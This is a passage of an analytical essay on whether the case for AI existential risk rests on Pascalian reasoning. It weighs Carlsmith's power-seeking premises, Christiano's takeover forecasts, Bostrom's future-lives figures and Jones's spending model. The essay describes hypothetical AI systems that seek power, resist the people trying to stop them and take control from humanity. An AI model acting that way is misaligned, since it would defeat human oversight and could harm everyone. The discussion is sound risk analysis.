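Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the most explicit argument based on a sizeable probability of catastrophe. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

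| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
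| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith calls this "a disturbingly substantive risk". In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Only the sixth premise concerns the long-term future. Without it, the product is 5.4%, which is the probability that people alive at the time lose control of their lives. The cap therefore changes almost nothing, and no probability in the table is close to one in a million. Losing control may not mean dying, so the expected deaths depend on how many people an AI takeover would kill. At 5.4%, they would be about 430 million if it killed everyone and 43 million if it killed one person in ten.

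The fifth premise is a claim about severity, so evidence about tails could count against it. Damage of $1 trillion is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which was about $160 billion. Suppose we treat the disempowerment of humanity as a loss 1,000 times larger than $1 trillion. Under a power law with exponent 1, damage that had passed $1 trillion would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching that size. Carlsmith puts this chance at 40%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13, far below anything in the records of wars and pandemics.

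However, he bases the 40% on the argument that ordinary accidents are passive, not on extending a curve. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it. If he is right, we can learn little from smaller failures about how far such a system would get, and the outcome resembles Case C, the single 5% chance of losing everyone. If 1 in 1,000 is a better figure than 40%, the overall risk falls to about 1 in 7,800.

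Carlsmith says his numbers are uncertain. With low and high guesses for each premise, his overall probability ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, and he is generally suspicious of detailed stories about the future, which tend to go wrong in ways nobody discussed.

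Splitting a forecast into steps can also bias it. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in six premises. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who responded to the report, objected that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If humanity needed five independent precautions to work, each with an 80% chance, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of surviving. Soares put the three premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives about 77%, or 15 times Carlsmith's figure. The gap is a good reason to distrust both totals, but both are far above the tiny probabilities that Pascalian arguments rely on.

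Carlsmith says that he is not assessing what anyone could do about the risk. His premises support a claim about baseline risk, so anyone who cites them to justify spending money still has to show that the spending would help.

### Near certainty, and a coin flip

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, states its conclusion in its title. "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The overall risk also depends on whether somebody builds it. But if building it would almost certainly kill everyone, even a 10% chance that someone does so means close to 800 million expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. A critic who accepted the 10% would have to put the chance that superintelligence, once built, kills everyone below 1 in 100,000 to bring the overall risk below one in a million. Yudkowsky, who invented the mugger, has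 also written that he rejects any argument about existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by a large impact.

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, and later led AI safety work for the US government. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the sentence Christiano called his most important: "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years."

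He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as unable to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He puts the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

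A few days later, he gave shorter-term figures in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If developers took no precautions that slowed them down much, he put that risk significantly above 10% and the chance of superintelligence within the year at about one in three. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these last two figures imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time. That fits his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control.

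These statements concern only people now alive and the next few years, so they pass both tests easily. Their weakness is that the probability rests on one person's judgement, even if that person is unusually well placed to judge.

The short horizon makes the forecast easier to check than Carlsmith's, but three years without a takeover would not settle whether it was right. Someone who began evenly divided between a three-year risk of 50% and one of 1% should still give the 50% figure a 34% chance of having been right. And if governments slow AI down, as Christiano wants, the forecast will not be tested.

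### Bostrom's future lives

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes the clearest argument from astronomical stakes. It covers existential risks in general, with machine intelligence as one example. Bostrom starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone would also prevent all later history.

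Bostrom then estimates how many people could live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there could be at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. If future minds run on computers and spread through space, he gets 10⁵² lives. Using the smaller estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save an expected 100 million lives.

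Bostrom's more extravagant example gives the 10⁵² estimate only a 1% chance of being right and supposes that the risk falls by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values this reduction at 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give 10³⁰, so he understates the result by a factor of 10 billion, but correcting the error would not change his argument, which is typical of Pascalian reasoning. He suggests that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" could be worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

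If the loss is capped at 8 billion deaths, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 80 expected lives, and cutting it by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point saves less than a billionth of a life. An action would have to cut the risk by more than 12.5 percentage points to save more expected lives than the certain rescue of a billion people. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a cut of just over one in 10 million is enough.

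The effect of ignoring tiny probabilities is less clear, because of Tarsney's distinction between improbable outcomes and small changes in the chance of a probable one. The probability of extinction is not negligible on Bostrom's figures, so a rule that ignores only improbable outcomes does not change his calculation, but a rule that ignores tiny changes in probability excludes both of his examples.

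The cap does not refute Bostrom. He assumes that a life counts equally whenever it is lived and whether or not the person would have existed anyway, and he acknowledges that moral theories disagree about this. But his comparison with a billion present lives depends on that assumption.

In the same paper, Bostrom also reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10% to 20%. At the low end of that range, if the catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is about 800 million, so extinction would deserve serious attention even without counting future lives. Bostrom uses Ord and colleagues' point that a reassuring analysis may be flawed, and he cites Weitzman, though Bostrom's own calculation doesn't involve a fat tail.

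Bostrom joins these arguments in a way that makes them easy to confuse. He writes that "perhaps the strongest reason" for judging the total risk significant is the size of what is at stake. Larger stakes make a risk matter more without making it more likely. Anyone who reads "significant" as "probable" will mistake his reason to care about a low probability for evidence of a high one.

His practical advice is milder than his arithmetic implies. He proposes maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, a rule he calls "maxipok", but only as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims. Yet he also suggests that if someone saved a billion lives, the effect on the chance of extinction, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives. On that view, nearly every choice could depend on its remote side effects.

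### A pint of beer

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows where that reasoning leads. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity, and that the brewery is developing the only vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the story about the brewery one in a million. Multiplying these gives a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of saving Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, so buying the pint would save ten lives in expectation.

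Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out early from some other cause, and he puts the chance at 99%. That still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 days. The stranger mistakenly says 200 days, an error in Pascal's favour, but Pascal still buys the pint.

The stranger then tells Pascal that no mugger is needed, because every action has some chance of ending the world. If Pascal drives to the shop near the embassies, he might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a nuclear peace treaty. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might make some future leader more aggressive. The stranger agrees that such stories exist for every action but denies that they are all exactly equally probable. So someone who maximises expected value must choose groceries based on their effect on human extinction.

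Balfour's stranger threatens a plague, but the arithmetic would be the same for a rogue AI. With the loss capped, buying the pint saves 8 millionths of a life in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth $80, far more than the beer costs, so the cap doesn't fully defeat the stranger's argument. But if a charity could save a life for £5,000, Pascal would do better to donate his £2, which would save 50 times as many expected lives as the pint. Ignoring tiny probabilities would reduce the pint's value to zero. The cap therefore removes most of the argument's force, and the rest depends on a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ that Pascal made up.

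Balfour's dialogue is a good objection to Bostrom's calculation because it uses Bostrom's own numbers and his rule for combining them. It does not affect Carlsmith's or Christiano's arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on the figure of 10¹⁶ lives.

### Precaution and shared failures

Cases for AI risk that depend on a fat tail are harder to find. Weitzman named rogue computers as a candidate without arguing for it, and the conjecture by Trout and colleagues about heavy-tailed losses concerns insurance. Staff at the International Monetary Fund came closer in a May 2026 article, which DebateUS reposts in part. They warn that one weakness could spread across many institutions and shock the whole economy, because banks share software, cloud providers and AI models with one another, and share digital foundations with energy and telecommunications.

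Sharing a system can fatten the tail of losses. Suppose each of 1,000 banks has a 1% chance per year of a crippling attack. If the attacks are independent, about ten banks suffer one each year, and a year with a hundred is practically impossible. If all the banks depend on one AI model that attackers break once a century, all 1,000 fail together in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99. The average is ten a year in both cases. Sharing therefore adds to the expected loss only if a thousand simultaneous failures do more than a thousand times the damage of one. This is plausible, since simultaneous failures could cause the lost confidence, disrupted payments and forced sales of assets that the IMF staff mention.

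This argument passes both tests because it doesn't involve minute probabilities, and the losses it describes are nowhere near 8 billion deaths. It is not about AI taking over, and the IMF staff do not fit a severity distribution. It is a reason to make banks less dependent on the same few suppliers, and someone who thinks AI cannot cause human extinction could still accept all of it.

Other writers appeal to precaution without relying on fat tails. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Brennan argues that uncertainty about whether a technology will drive humanity extinct justifies strict regulation, and that society should proceed freely only with technologies it knows will not cause extinction. Taken literally, this rule would stop malaria vaccines, since nobody can be certain about anything. Brennan answers that most technologies have a negligible chance of killing everyone, and that AI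 is different because the people building it say it might. The rule therefore depends on a probability threshold. It amounts to an argument from a sizeable probability, with a low bar for what counts as sizeable and the burden of proof on the developer.

Leben sets out, and eventually rejects, an openly Pascalian case against creating AI. This case is also a mixture. It relies on an infinite loss, but Leben also says that opponents of AI such as Bostrom have made a very good case that the probability of that loss is significantly high. If they have, the case for caution would be strong even without the infinite loss. Leben concludes that creating AI is the better choice, because an infinite loss from not creating it would cancel the first. Without the infinities, that conclusion would depend on which of the two risks is larger.

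The table shows how each argument fares.

| Text | What its conclusion needs | Loss capped at 8 billion deaths | Tiny probabilities dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | A baseline risk of about 5% | Holds | Holds |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near-certain death if anyone builds superintelligence | Holds | Holds |
| Christiano, in Wells | A high chance of takeover within three years | Holds | Holds |
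| Bostrom | At least 10¹⁶ future lives | Fails against a billion present lives | Fails if the rule covers changes in probability |
| Balfour's mugger | 10¹⁶ future lives and a 10⁻¹⁵ chance | Loses to an ordinary charity | Fails |
| The case against AI that Leben rejects | An infinite loss | Depends on a probability he does not state | Depends on the same probability |
| IMF staff, in DebateUS | Failures that spread between institutions | Holds | Holds |
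| *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* | A risk of about 1% | Holds | Holds |

### Matthews and the wizard

The journalist Dylan Matthews made one of the best-known accusations of Pascalian reasoning after a 2015 conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. A blog post, *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), reprints the main passages of his article. Matthews says attendees commonly told him that even a tiny reduction in AI risk would be worth more than any work on global poverty, because 10⁵² people might exist in the future.

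He replied with the example of a wizard who demands $10 for a spell to prevent human extinction. The chance that the wizard is telling the truth might be around 1 in 10¹⁹, but by the same logic, one should pay. The analogy fairly describes the argument he heard and fits Bostrom's paper, which contains the same figure of 10⁵², but it does not fit Carlsmith's, which came out six years later.

Matthews also objected that nobody can estimate the chances precisely enough. In a passage quoted in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, he supposes that a donation might cut the probability of doom by 10⁻¹⁷ or by only 10⁻⁶⁵. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the donation saves 10³⁵ expected lives in the first case and a ten-trillionth of a life in the second. He had no faith that anyone could tell which figure was right.

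This second objection is weaker than the wizard example. Someone who maximises expected value can average the estimates without knowing which is right. If the 10⁻¹⁷ figure has even a one in a million chance of being correct, the donation still saves 10²⁹ expected lives. When the stake is astronomical, the most favourable estimate always dominates the average, so uncertainty about the probability doesn't change the conclusion. To avoid that conclusion, Matthews has to reject the rule of multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results, as his wizard example suggests we should.

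The same doubt is better expressed through the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect that *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* applies to reasoning of this kind. Every estimate of how much good an action does contains errors. The action with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because its errors were favourable, and this matters most for the most speculative actions. A donor who compares hundreds of long shots and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to do less good than estimated, and should lower the estimate before comparing it with a well-tested charity.

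Matthews has since written, in *The AI people have been right a lot* (April 2026), that it is extremely obvious he was wrong to dismiss people who expected AI to become hugely important. He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, so he isn't a neutral judge. He retracts his view of the technology but doesn't discuss the wizard. He can consistently hold that the attendees were right about AI and that some of them had a bad argument for working on it.

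Other sceptics dispute the probability directly. Carlsmith lists the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2018 criticisms among the objections he set out to answer. Pinker's best-known point is that an intelligent system need not want to dominate anyone. This challenges Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking, and its relevance does not depend on counting future lives.

### Large stakes and small probabilities

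The most common reply to the charge is that the probabilities aren't small. For a magazine article, Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave a chance of one in a sextillion and then appealed to septillions of future beings. Brennan compares a 10% risk to visiting a library that gives away ice cream on one unknown day a week, where the chance of ice cream is high enough to justify a visit without an enormous payoff.

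These answers show how people in the field argue, which is the point in dispute. They are poor evidence about the risk itself because, as Brennan recognises, the people who take such jobs already expect a disaster. Brennan's own guess is "maybe 1%", which would still mean 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

Yudkowsky made a more general reply years earlier. He argued that Pascal's wager fails because the probability of the Christian God is tiny and because other possible gods would punish the same belief just as severely, not because the reward is huge. He used the name "Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy" for the mistake of hearing about a huge reward, recognising the wager, and assuming without checking that the probability must be tiny too. His example was cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which he thinks has a substantial chance of working.

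He is right that we can't infer the probability from the size of the stake. But when an advocate describes an enormous payoff and leaves out its probability, which is the number that matters, the listener can reasonably ask whether the argument is Pascal's wager again. The attendees who told Matthews about 10⁵² people gave him reason to make that comparison.

Yudkowsky has also said that he regrets inventing the term "Pascal's mugging", because people now use it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, however likely the outcome. His original puzzle needed numbers like 3↑↑↑↑3, which are too large for any penalty on complicated stories to offset. Bostrom's 10⁵² is tiny by comparison, and under the same penalty, 173 extra bits of description (about 22 typed characters) are enough to cancel it.

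Bostrom's calculation is therefore not a mugging by Yudkowsky's definition. It is still Pascalian in the broader sense, because it bases a decision on a tiny probability attached to an astronomical stake. Yudkowsky avoids such calculations for a different reason. He thinks that, with several powerful technologies on the way, anyone trying to affect the long-term future should be able to find a way with a moderate chance of success, and so need not rely on a tiny one. Critics reply that even if the baseline risk is high, one person's chance of changing the outcome may be tiny.

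### Reasoning without a record

Some sceptics say that this exchange about numbers misses their point. They object that Pascal derived a duty to act from an argument with no record of evidence behind it. In their view, an estimate of 10% or 50% has the same defect if it comes from an argument alone, and the defect is more serious when people use the estimate to justify laws.

This reading has some historical support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* counts four arguments in the section of the *Pensées* where the wager appears. In one, Pascal treats the chance that God exists as one half, which the encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* regard as a lapse. If readers find the wager unconvincing even at one half, a low probability cannot be the only thing wrong with it.

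However, Pascal could ignore evidence about the probability because an infinite reward gives the same answer at any probability above zero. We can check whether an argument about AI has this feature by dividing its probability by a million. Bostrom's extravagant example still saves 10²⁴ expected lives. Carlsmith's 5% becomes 1 in 20 million, which is too small to call a "disturbingly substantive" risk. His conclusion depends on the number, so evidence about the number can overturn it. Sceptics can still object, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that forecasters cannot justify such probabilities. That objection is serious, but comparing Carlsmith to Pascal does not strengthen it.

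Matthews's change of mind is relevant to how far to trust reasoning that has no track record. He recalls that in 2015 the case for transformative AI had to rely on abstract argument and extrapolation, which he distrusted. He now says that this kind of reasoning worked "shockingly well" in predicting that AI would become very powerful, though he also points to the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where it went badly wrong. The separate forecast that powerful AI will take control from people has not yet been tested. The successful prediction makes Carlsmith's first premise seem more likely than the 65% he gave it, but it gives much less support to his fifth.

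Brennan answers the demand for evidence with environmental examples. Companies once argued that governments should wait for certainty about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and waiting would have allowed great damage. The comparison supports acting before anyone is certain, but regulators in those cases could point to measurements, such as the thinning of the ozone layer. The nearest equivalents for AI are tests of the premises in Carlsmith's argument. He thought, for example, that training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it. If tests showed that it did, and the probability of his third premise fell from 40% to 4%, his overall estimate would fall to 0.5%. If systems kept seeking power despite such training, and that probability rose to 80%, his estimate would rise to 10%.

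## Calculations of what one decision changes

Someone who accepts a 5% or 10% baseline risk can still call work on AI safety Pascalian, because one person may have almost no chance of affecting the outcome. Elliott Thornley raises this point in an April 2026 forum post, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. Thornley argues that critics are right to focus on one person's chance of making a difference, but that they underestimate it.

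### God's coin

Thornley imagines that at the end of time God will flip a coin, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a 1 in a "bajillion" chance that he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the coin will settle the fate of 10 bajillion people. You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and he replies that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50%.

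That reply is no reason to hand over a wallet, because paying the stranger barely changes the 50%. Quoting a high probability of doom is no better an answer on its own.

Thornley thinks a reader's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to avoid the charge, because the situation is still unsettled and most readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. But Thornley gives no number, and being four steps from a president is weak evidence of influence, since it is true of many people who have none. Suppose an adviser has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the reason a government adopts a policy, and the policy would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 300. The adviser's chance of averting extinction is then 1 in 3 million, which amounts to about 2,700 expected lives saved among the 8 billion people now alive. These numbers are invented,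 but an argument from personal connections needs numbers of this kind.

A commenter on the post objects that an action with a small chance of preventing the catastrophe may also have a small chance of causing it. Many people in the field believe that some respected projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agrees that both chances count. If the adviser's policy also had a 1 in 4 million chance of causing a catastrophe, the net benefit would fall to 1 in 12 million. If that chance were 1 in 2 million, the adviser would do better not to pursue the policy.

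### From one donation to a billion dollars

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate the probability that spending money will make a difference. They argue that the far-future effects of our most important decisions matter more than the near-term ones, so they count future lives, as Bostrom does. Their probability estimate does not depend on that view.

They start from expert estimates of a 1% to 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and lower this to 0.1% over the coming century to be conservative. They then assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying 0.1% by 1% gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that the money prevents a catastrophe.

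The 1% is their own judgement, and they say no hard quantitative evidence exists. They made that judgement when the only major foundation focusing on the problem spent less than $30 million a year on it. They also expect each additional dollar to achieve less than the last.

For individuals, they scale the figure down in proportion, so a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. (One passage gives the larger budget as $10 billion, but the arithmetic works only with $1 billion.) They think similar reasoning favours a career in AI safety research over one in development economics, but give no figure for a career. If a 40-year career does as much good as $200,000 a year of well-targeted spending, it is equivalent to spending $8 million in total.

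The table caps the loss at 8 billion deaths and assumes the catastrophe would kill everyone. The last column uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that anti-malarial bed nets save one life for about $4,000.

| Decision | Chance of preventing the catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Lives saved by spending the same sum on bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 donation | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 2.5 |
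| Career worth $8 million | 1 in 12.5 million | 640 | 2,000 |
| $1 billion budget | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 250,000 |

With the cap, bed nets are better by a factor of about three at every scale. Greaves and MacAskill reach the opposite conclusion because even their most restricted estimate includes 10¹⁴ future lives, which makes $100 spent on AI safety worth 100 lives. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, the same $100 is worth a trillion lives.

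A higher baseline risk would reverse the capped result, even without counting future lives. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, AI safety beats bed nets once the risk is above about 0.3%. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, just above that threshold, and the median expert put it at 3%, ten times the threshold. At 5%, the $1 billion would save 4 million expected lives, 16 times as many as bed nets. The comparison somewhat favours AI safety, because many people now alive will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century.

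As with Bostrom's examples, the effect of a rule that ignores tiny probabilities depends on whether it covers changes in probability. If it does, it excludes the donation and the career but keeps the $1 billion budget. Otherwise, it excludes none of the three rows. On these figures, a donor needs to give $100 million to have a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, or $2 million if the baseline risk is 5%.

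Greaves and MacAskill also consider a more pessimistic person, who puts the risk at 0.001% and thinks that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of it. That person should expect the money to save less than one life among people now alive. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination unreasonable but accept that this is contentious. The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 100 times lower than theirs, but the estimate of what the money achieves is 1,000 times lower. Evidence about whether safety work succeeds could therefore matter more than another survey about the probability of doom.

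They respond to the worry that such work may backfire by saying it would be "overly pessimistic" to think success is no more likely than harm. That is a reasonable assumption about the field as a whole, but it doesn't help a donor choose between two projects when experts disagree about which one is dangerous.

### Votes, seat belts and muggers

People often act on probabilities this small. Greaves and MacAskill note that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a helmet or a seat belt is fanatical. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots plan for engine failure before every take-off. In a close election with 10 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote may be between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million.

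These examples show that a one-in-a-million chance can justify a small precaution, but not that it justifies a large sacrifice. At $10 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of one death is worth $10. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive cuts the risk of death by about one in a billion, which is worth one cent. A commenter on Thornley's post asks how high the chance must be before someone should devote a career to a danger instead of taking small precautions. The answer depends on how much is at stake. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving all 8 billion people saves eight lives in expectation.

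Voting is a closer comparison because one act affects many people. If the better candidate's policies are worth $100 to each of 10 million residents, a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election is worth $100. In an election ten times the size, the chance would be about a tenth as large but ten times as many people would be affected, so the value would stay about the same. Anyone who ignores all chances below one in a million can't use this reason for voting in large elections, though they could still vote out of civic duty.

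Thornley's test therefore needs a qualification, because a tiny chance of making a difference is not enough to make an action Pascalian. One way to distinguish voters from the mugger's victim is to ask what happens when many people do the same thing. Ten million votes can decide an election, but handing over 10 million wallets would not make the stranger any more likely to have magic powers, since he either has them or doesn't. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* argues that the actions available in AI safety add up to a significant change.

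The evidence for the probability matters too. Crash records support the figure for seat belts, and past elections support the figure for voting, but Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety rests on two judgements, without any such record. Many contributions to AI safety can add up, as votes do, but nobody has measured what each one does, and in that respect the case resembles the stranger's offer.

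### Each act, or everyone's acts together

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) considers three ways that ignoring small probabilities might excuse a person from giving priority to the far future, and argues that all of them fail.

The simplest is to say that existential catastrophes are too improbable to consider. Kosonen replies that estimates of their probability this century are far above any reasonable threshold. Even if the estimates were below the threshold, the repaired version of discounting, which ignores only the tails, might still count extinction. Extinction may not be in either tail, because there is a fair chance that the future will be better than extinction and a fair chance that suffering will make the future worse than extinction.

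Another approach is to ignore unlikely futures with enormous populations, such as those in which people settle other planets or minds run on computers. Kosonen asks how many future lives would still make AI safety the better donation. A $10,000 donation to bed nets saves 2.5 lives. If the same donation to AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction, it saves more lives in expectation once the expected number of lives beyond the next century exceeds 25 billion.

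With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, that takes about 182 years. Kosonen calculates that humanity's total life expectancy would have to be at least 265 years, which allows an extinction risk of up to 0.38% a year, or about 31% a century. So Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion about AI needs some people who are not yet born, since the same donation saves only 0.8 expected lives among those now alive, but it does not need astronomical numbers of them. On Kosonen's figures, the case for pandemic prevention needs 125 trillion future lives and the case for asteroid detection needs 83,000 trillion, so both depend much more on a very long future.

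The hardest argument for Kosonen to answer is that one person's chance of making a difference is too small to count. She replies with an example in which an asteroid will hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Ten million people each have a launcher with a 1 in 2 million chance of stopping it, and firing has a small downside. If everyone fires, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. But if each person ignores chances below one in a million, nobody fires and the asteroid kills everyone.

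To avoid this result, people who ignore small probabilities have to apply the threshold to everyone's acts together. Kosonen then applies the same rule to AI safety. A hundred thousand donations of $10,000 make $1 billion, which, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. AI safety therefore passes the threshold if acts count together. If they count separately, ignoring small probabilities leads to disaster in the asteroid case, which is a reason to reject that policy. Kosonen concludes that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine concern for the far future either way.

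The choice of threshold still matters. Buffon's 1 in 10,000 would exclude even the combined $1 billion. Kosonen also reports two lower thresholds. The $1 billion narrowly passes Condorcet's, which is 1 in 144,768, and a single $10,000 donation easily passes Bradley Monton's, which is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

Kosonen mentions several reasons for counting acts together. Groups may have duties that their members share, or the best rule may be one that works well when everyone follows it. One person's choice may also be evidence of what similar people will choose. But each is a substantial theory, and none explains exactly whose acts to count. If we include people on distant planets who face asteroids of their own, whether we should fire depends on how many of those people there are.

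A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Kosonen's paper, rejects the collective approach. The commenter argues that someone who cares only about how well people's lives go should compare the options available to them, and no individual can choose what everybody else does. This is a strong objection to adding up acts for its own sake, but it leaves the asteroid problem unsolved. A person who ignores small changes in probability still has to accept that a population of such people would let the asteroid hit.

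A government, however, can order all the launchers to fire, or pay for the whole research programme, so its single decision has the combined effect. A threshold that excludes almost every private donation may therefore leave the case for public spending unaffected.

### How much a government should spend

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments should not base their policy on the far future, because doing so would require them to reduce existential risk even if this placed extreme burdens on people now alive. Shulman and Thornley think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports preventing catastrophes.

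The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does such an analysis for AI and gives future generations no value in the main calculation. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output because of a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Like Weitzman, he values a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average annual output of $85,000 per person.

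In the model, people divide their income between consumption and prevention for ten years. At the end of that period, they either die in an AI catastrophe or live out their lives. The best share of income to spend on prevention, *s*, satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *δ* is the risk that remains, *η* is the percentage fall in that risk when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their consumption. With rough lower bounds of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *v*, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

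The full model starts with a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a year's national output halves the removable half, and spending a second year's output halves what is left of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. That lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, so the policy has about a 1 in 300 chance of preventing the catastrophe.

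Jones then varies the inputs one at a time, and the share stays above 5% in every case. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0 and 2%, the average is 8.1%. Spending at least 1% of output is best in about 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing is best in 33%, because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. In the abstract of the book-chapter version, Jones repeats that spending at least 1% a year is justified in most of the scenarios.

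But on Jones's inputs, the recommended policy costs much more than it is worth. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. This reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The model measures spending against ten years of income but values a life at 180 times one year's consumption, which is only 18 times ten years' consumption. This makes survival look ten times as valuable as it should.

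The table compares Jones's results with those from the same equations when both quantities use ten-year periods. This report adds the row for a 5% risk.

| Inputs | Best annual share of output, Jones's units | Best annual share, matched units |
|---|---|---|
| Main case: 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
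| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | about 5% |

With matched units, the first dollar spent in the main case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and Jones's 15.8% is the right answer for a 10% risk. Spending on a 1% risk could also be justified if a life were valued at $24 million or more, which is possible if AI makes the survivors much richer or longer-lived.

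Jones's argument passes both tests in either version. The main calculation counts only people now alive, so capping the loss changes nothing. The baseline risk and the 1 in 300 change in it are both far above one in a million, and also above Buffon's 1 in 10,000. The argument relies on a sizeable probability, and correcting the units makes it depend even more on that probability. With the correct units, a 1% risk no longer justifies the spending if future generations don't count, but a 5% risk does.

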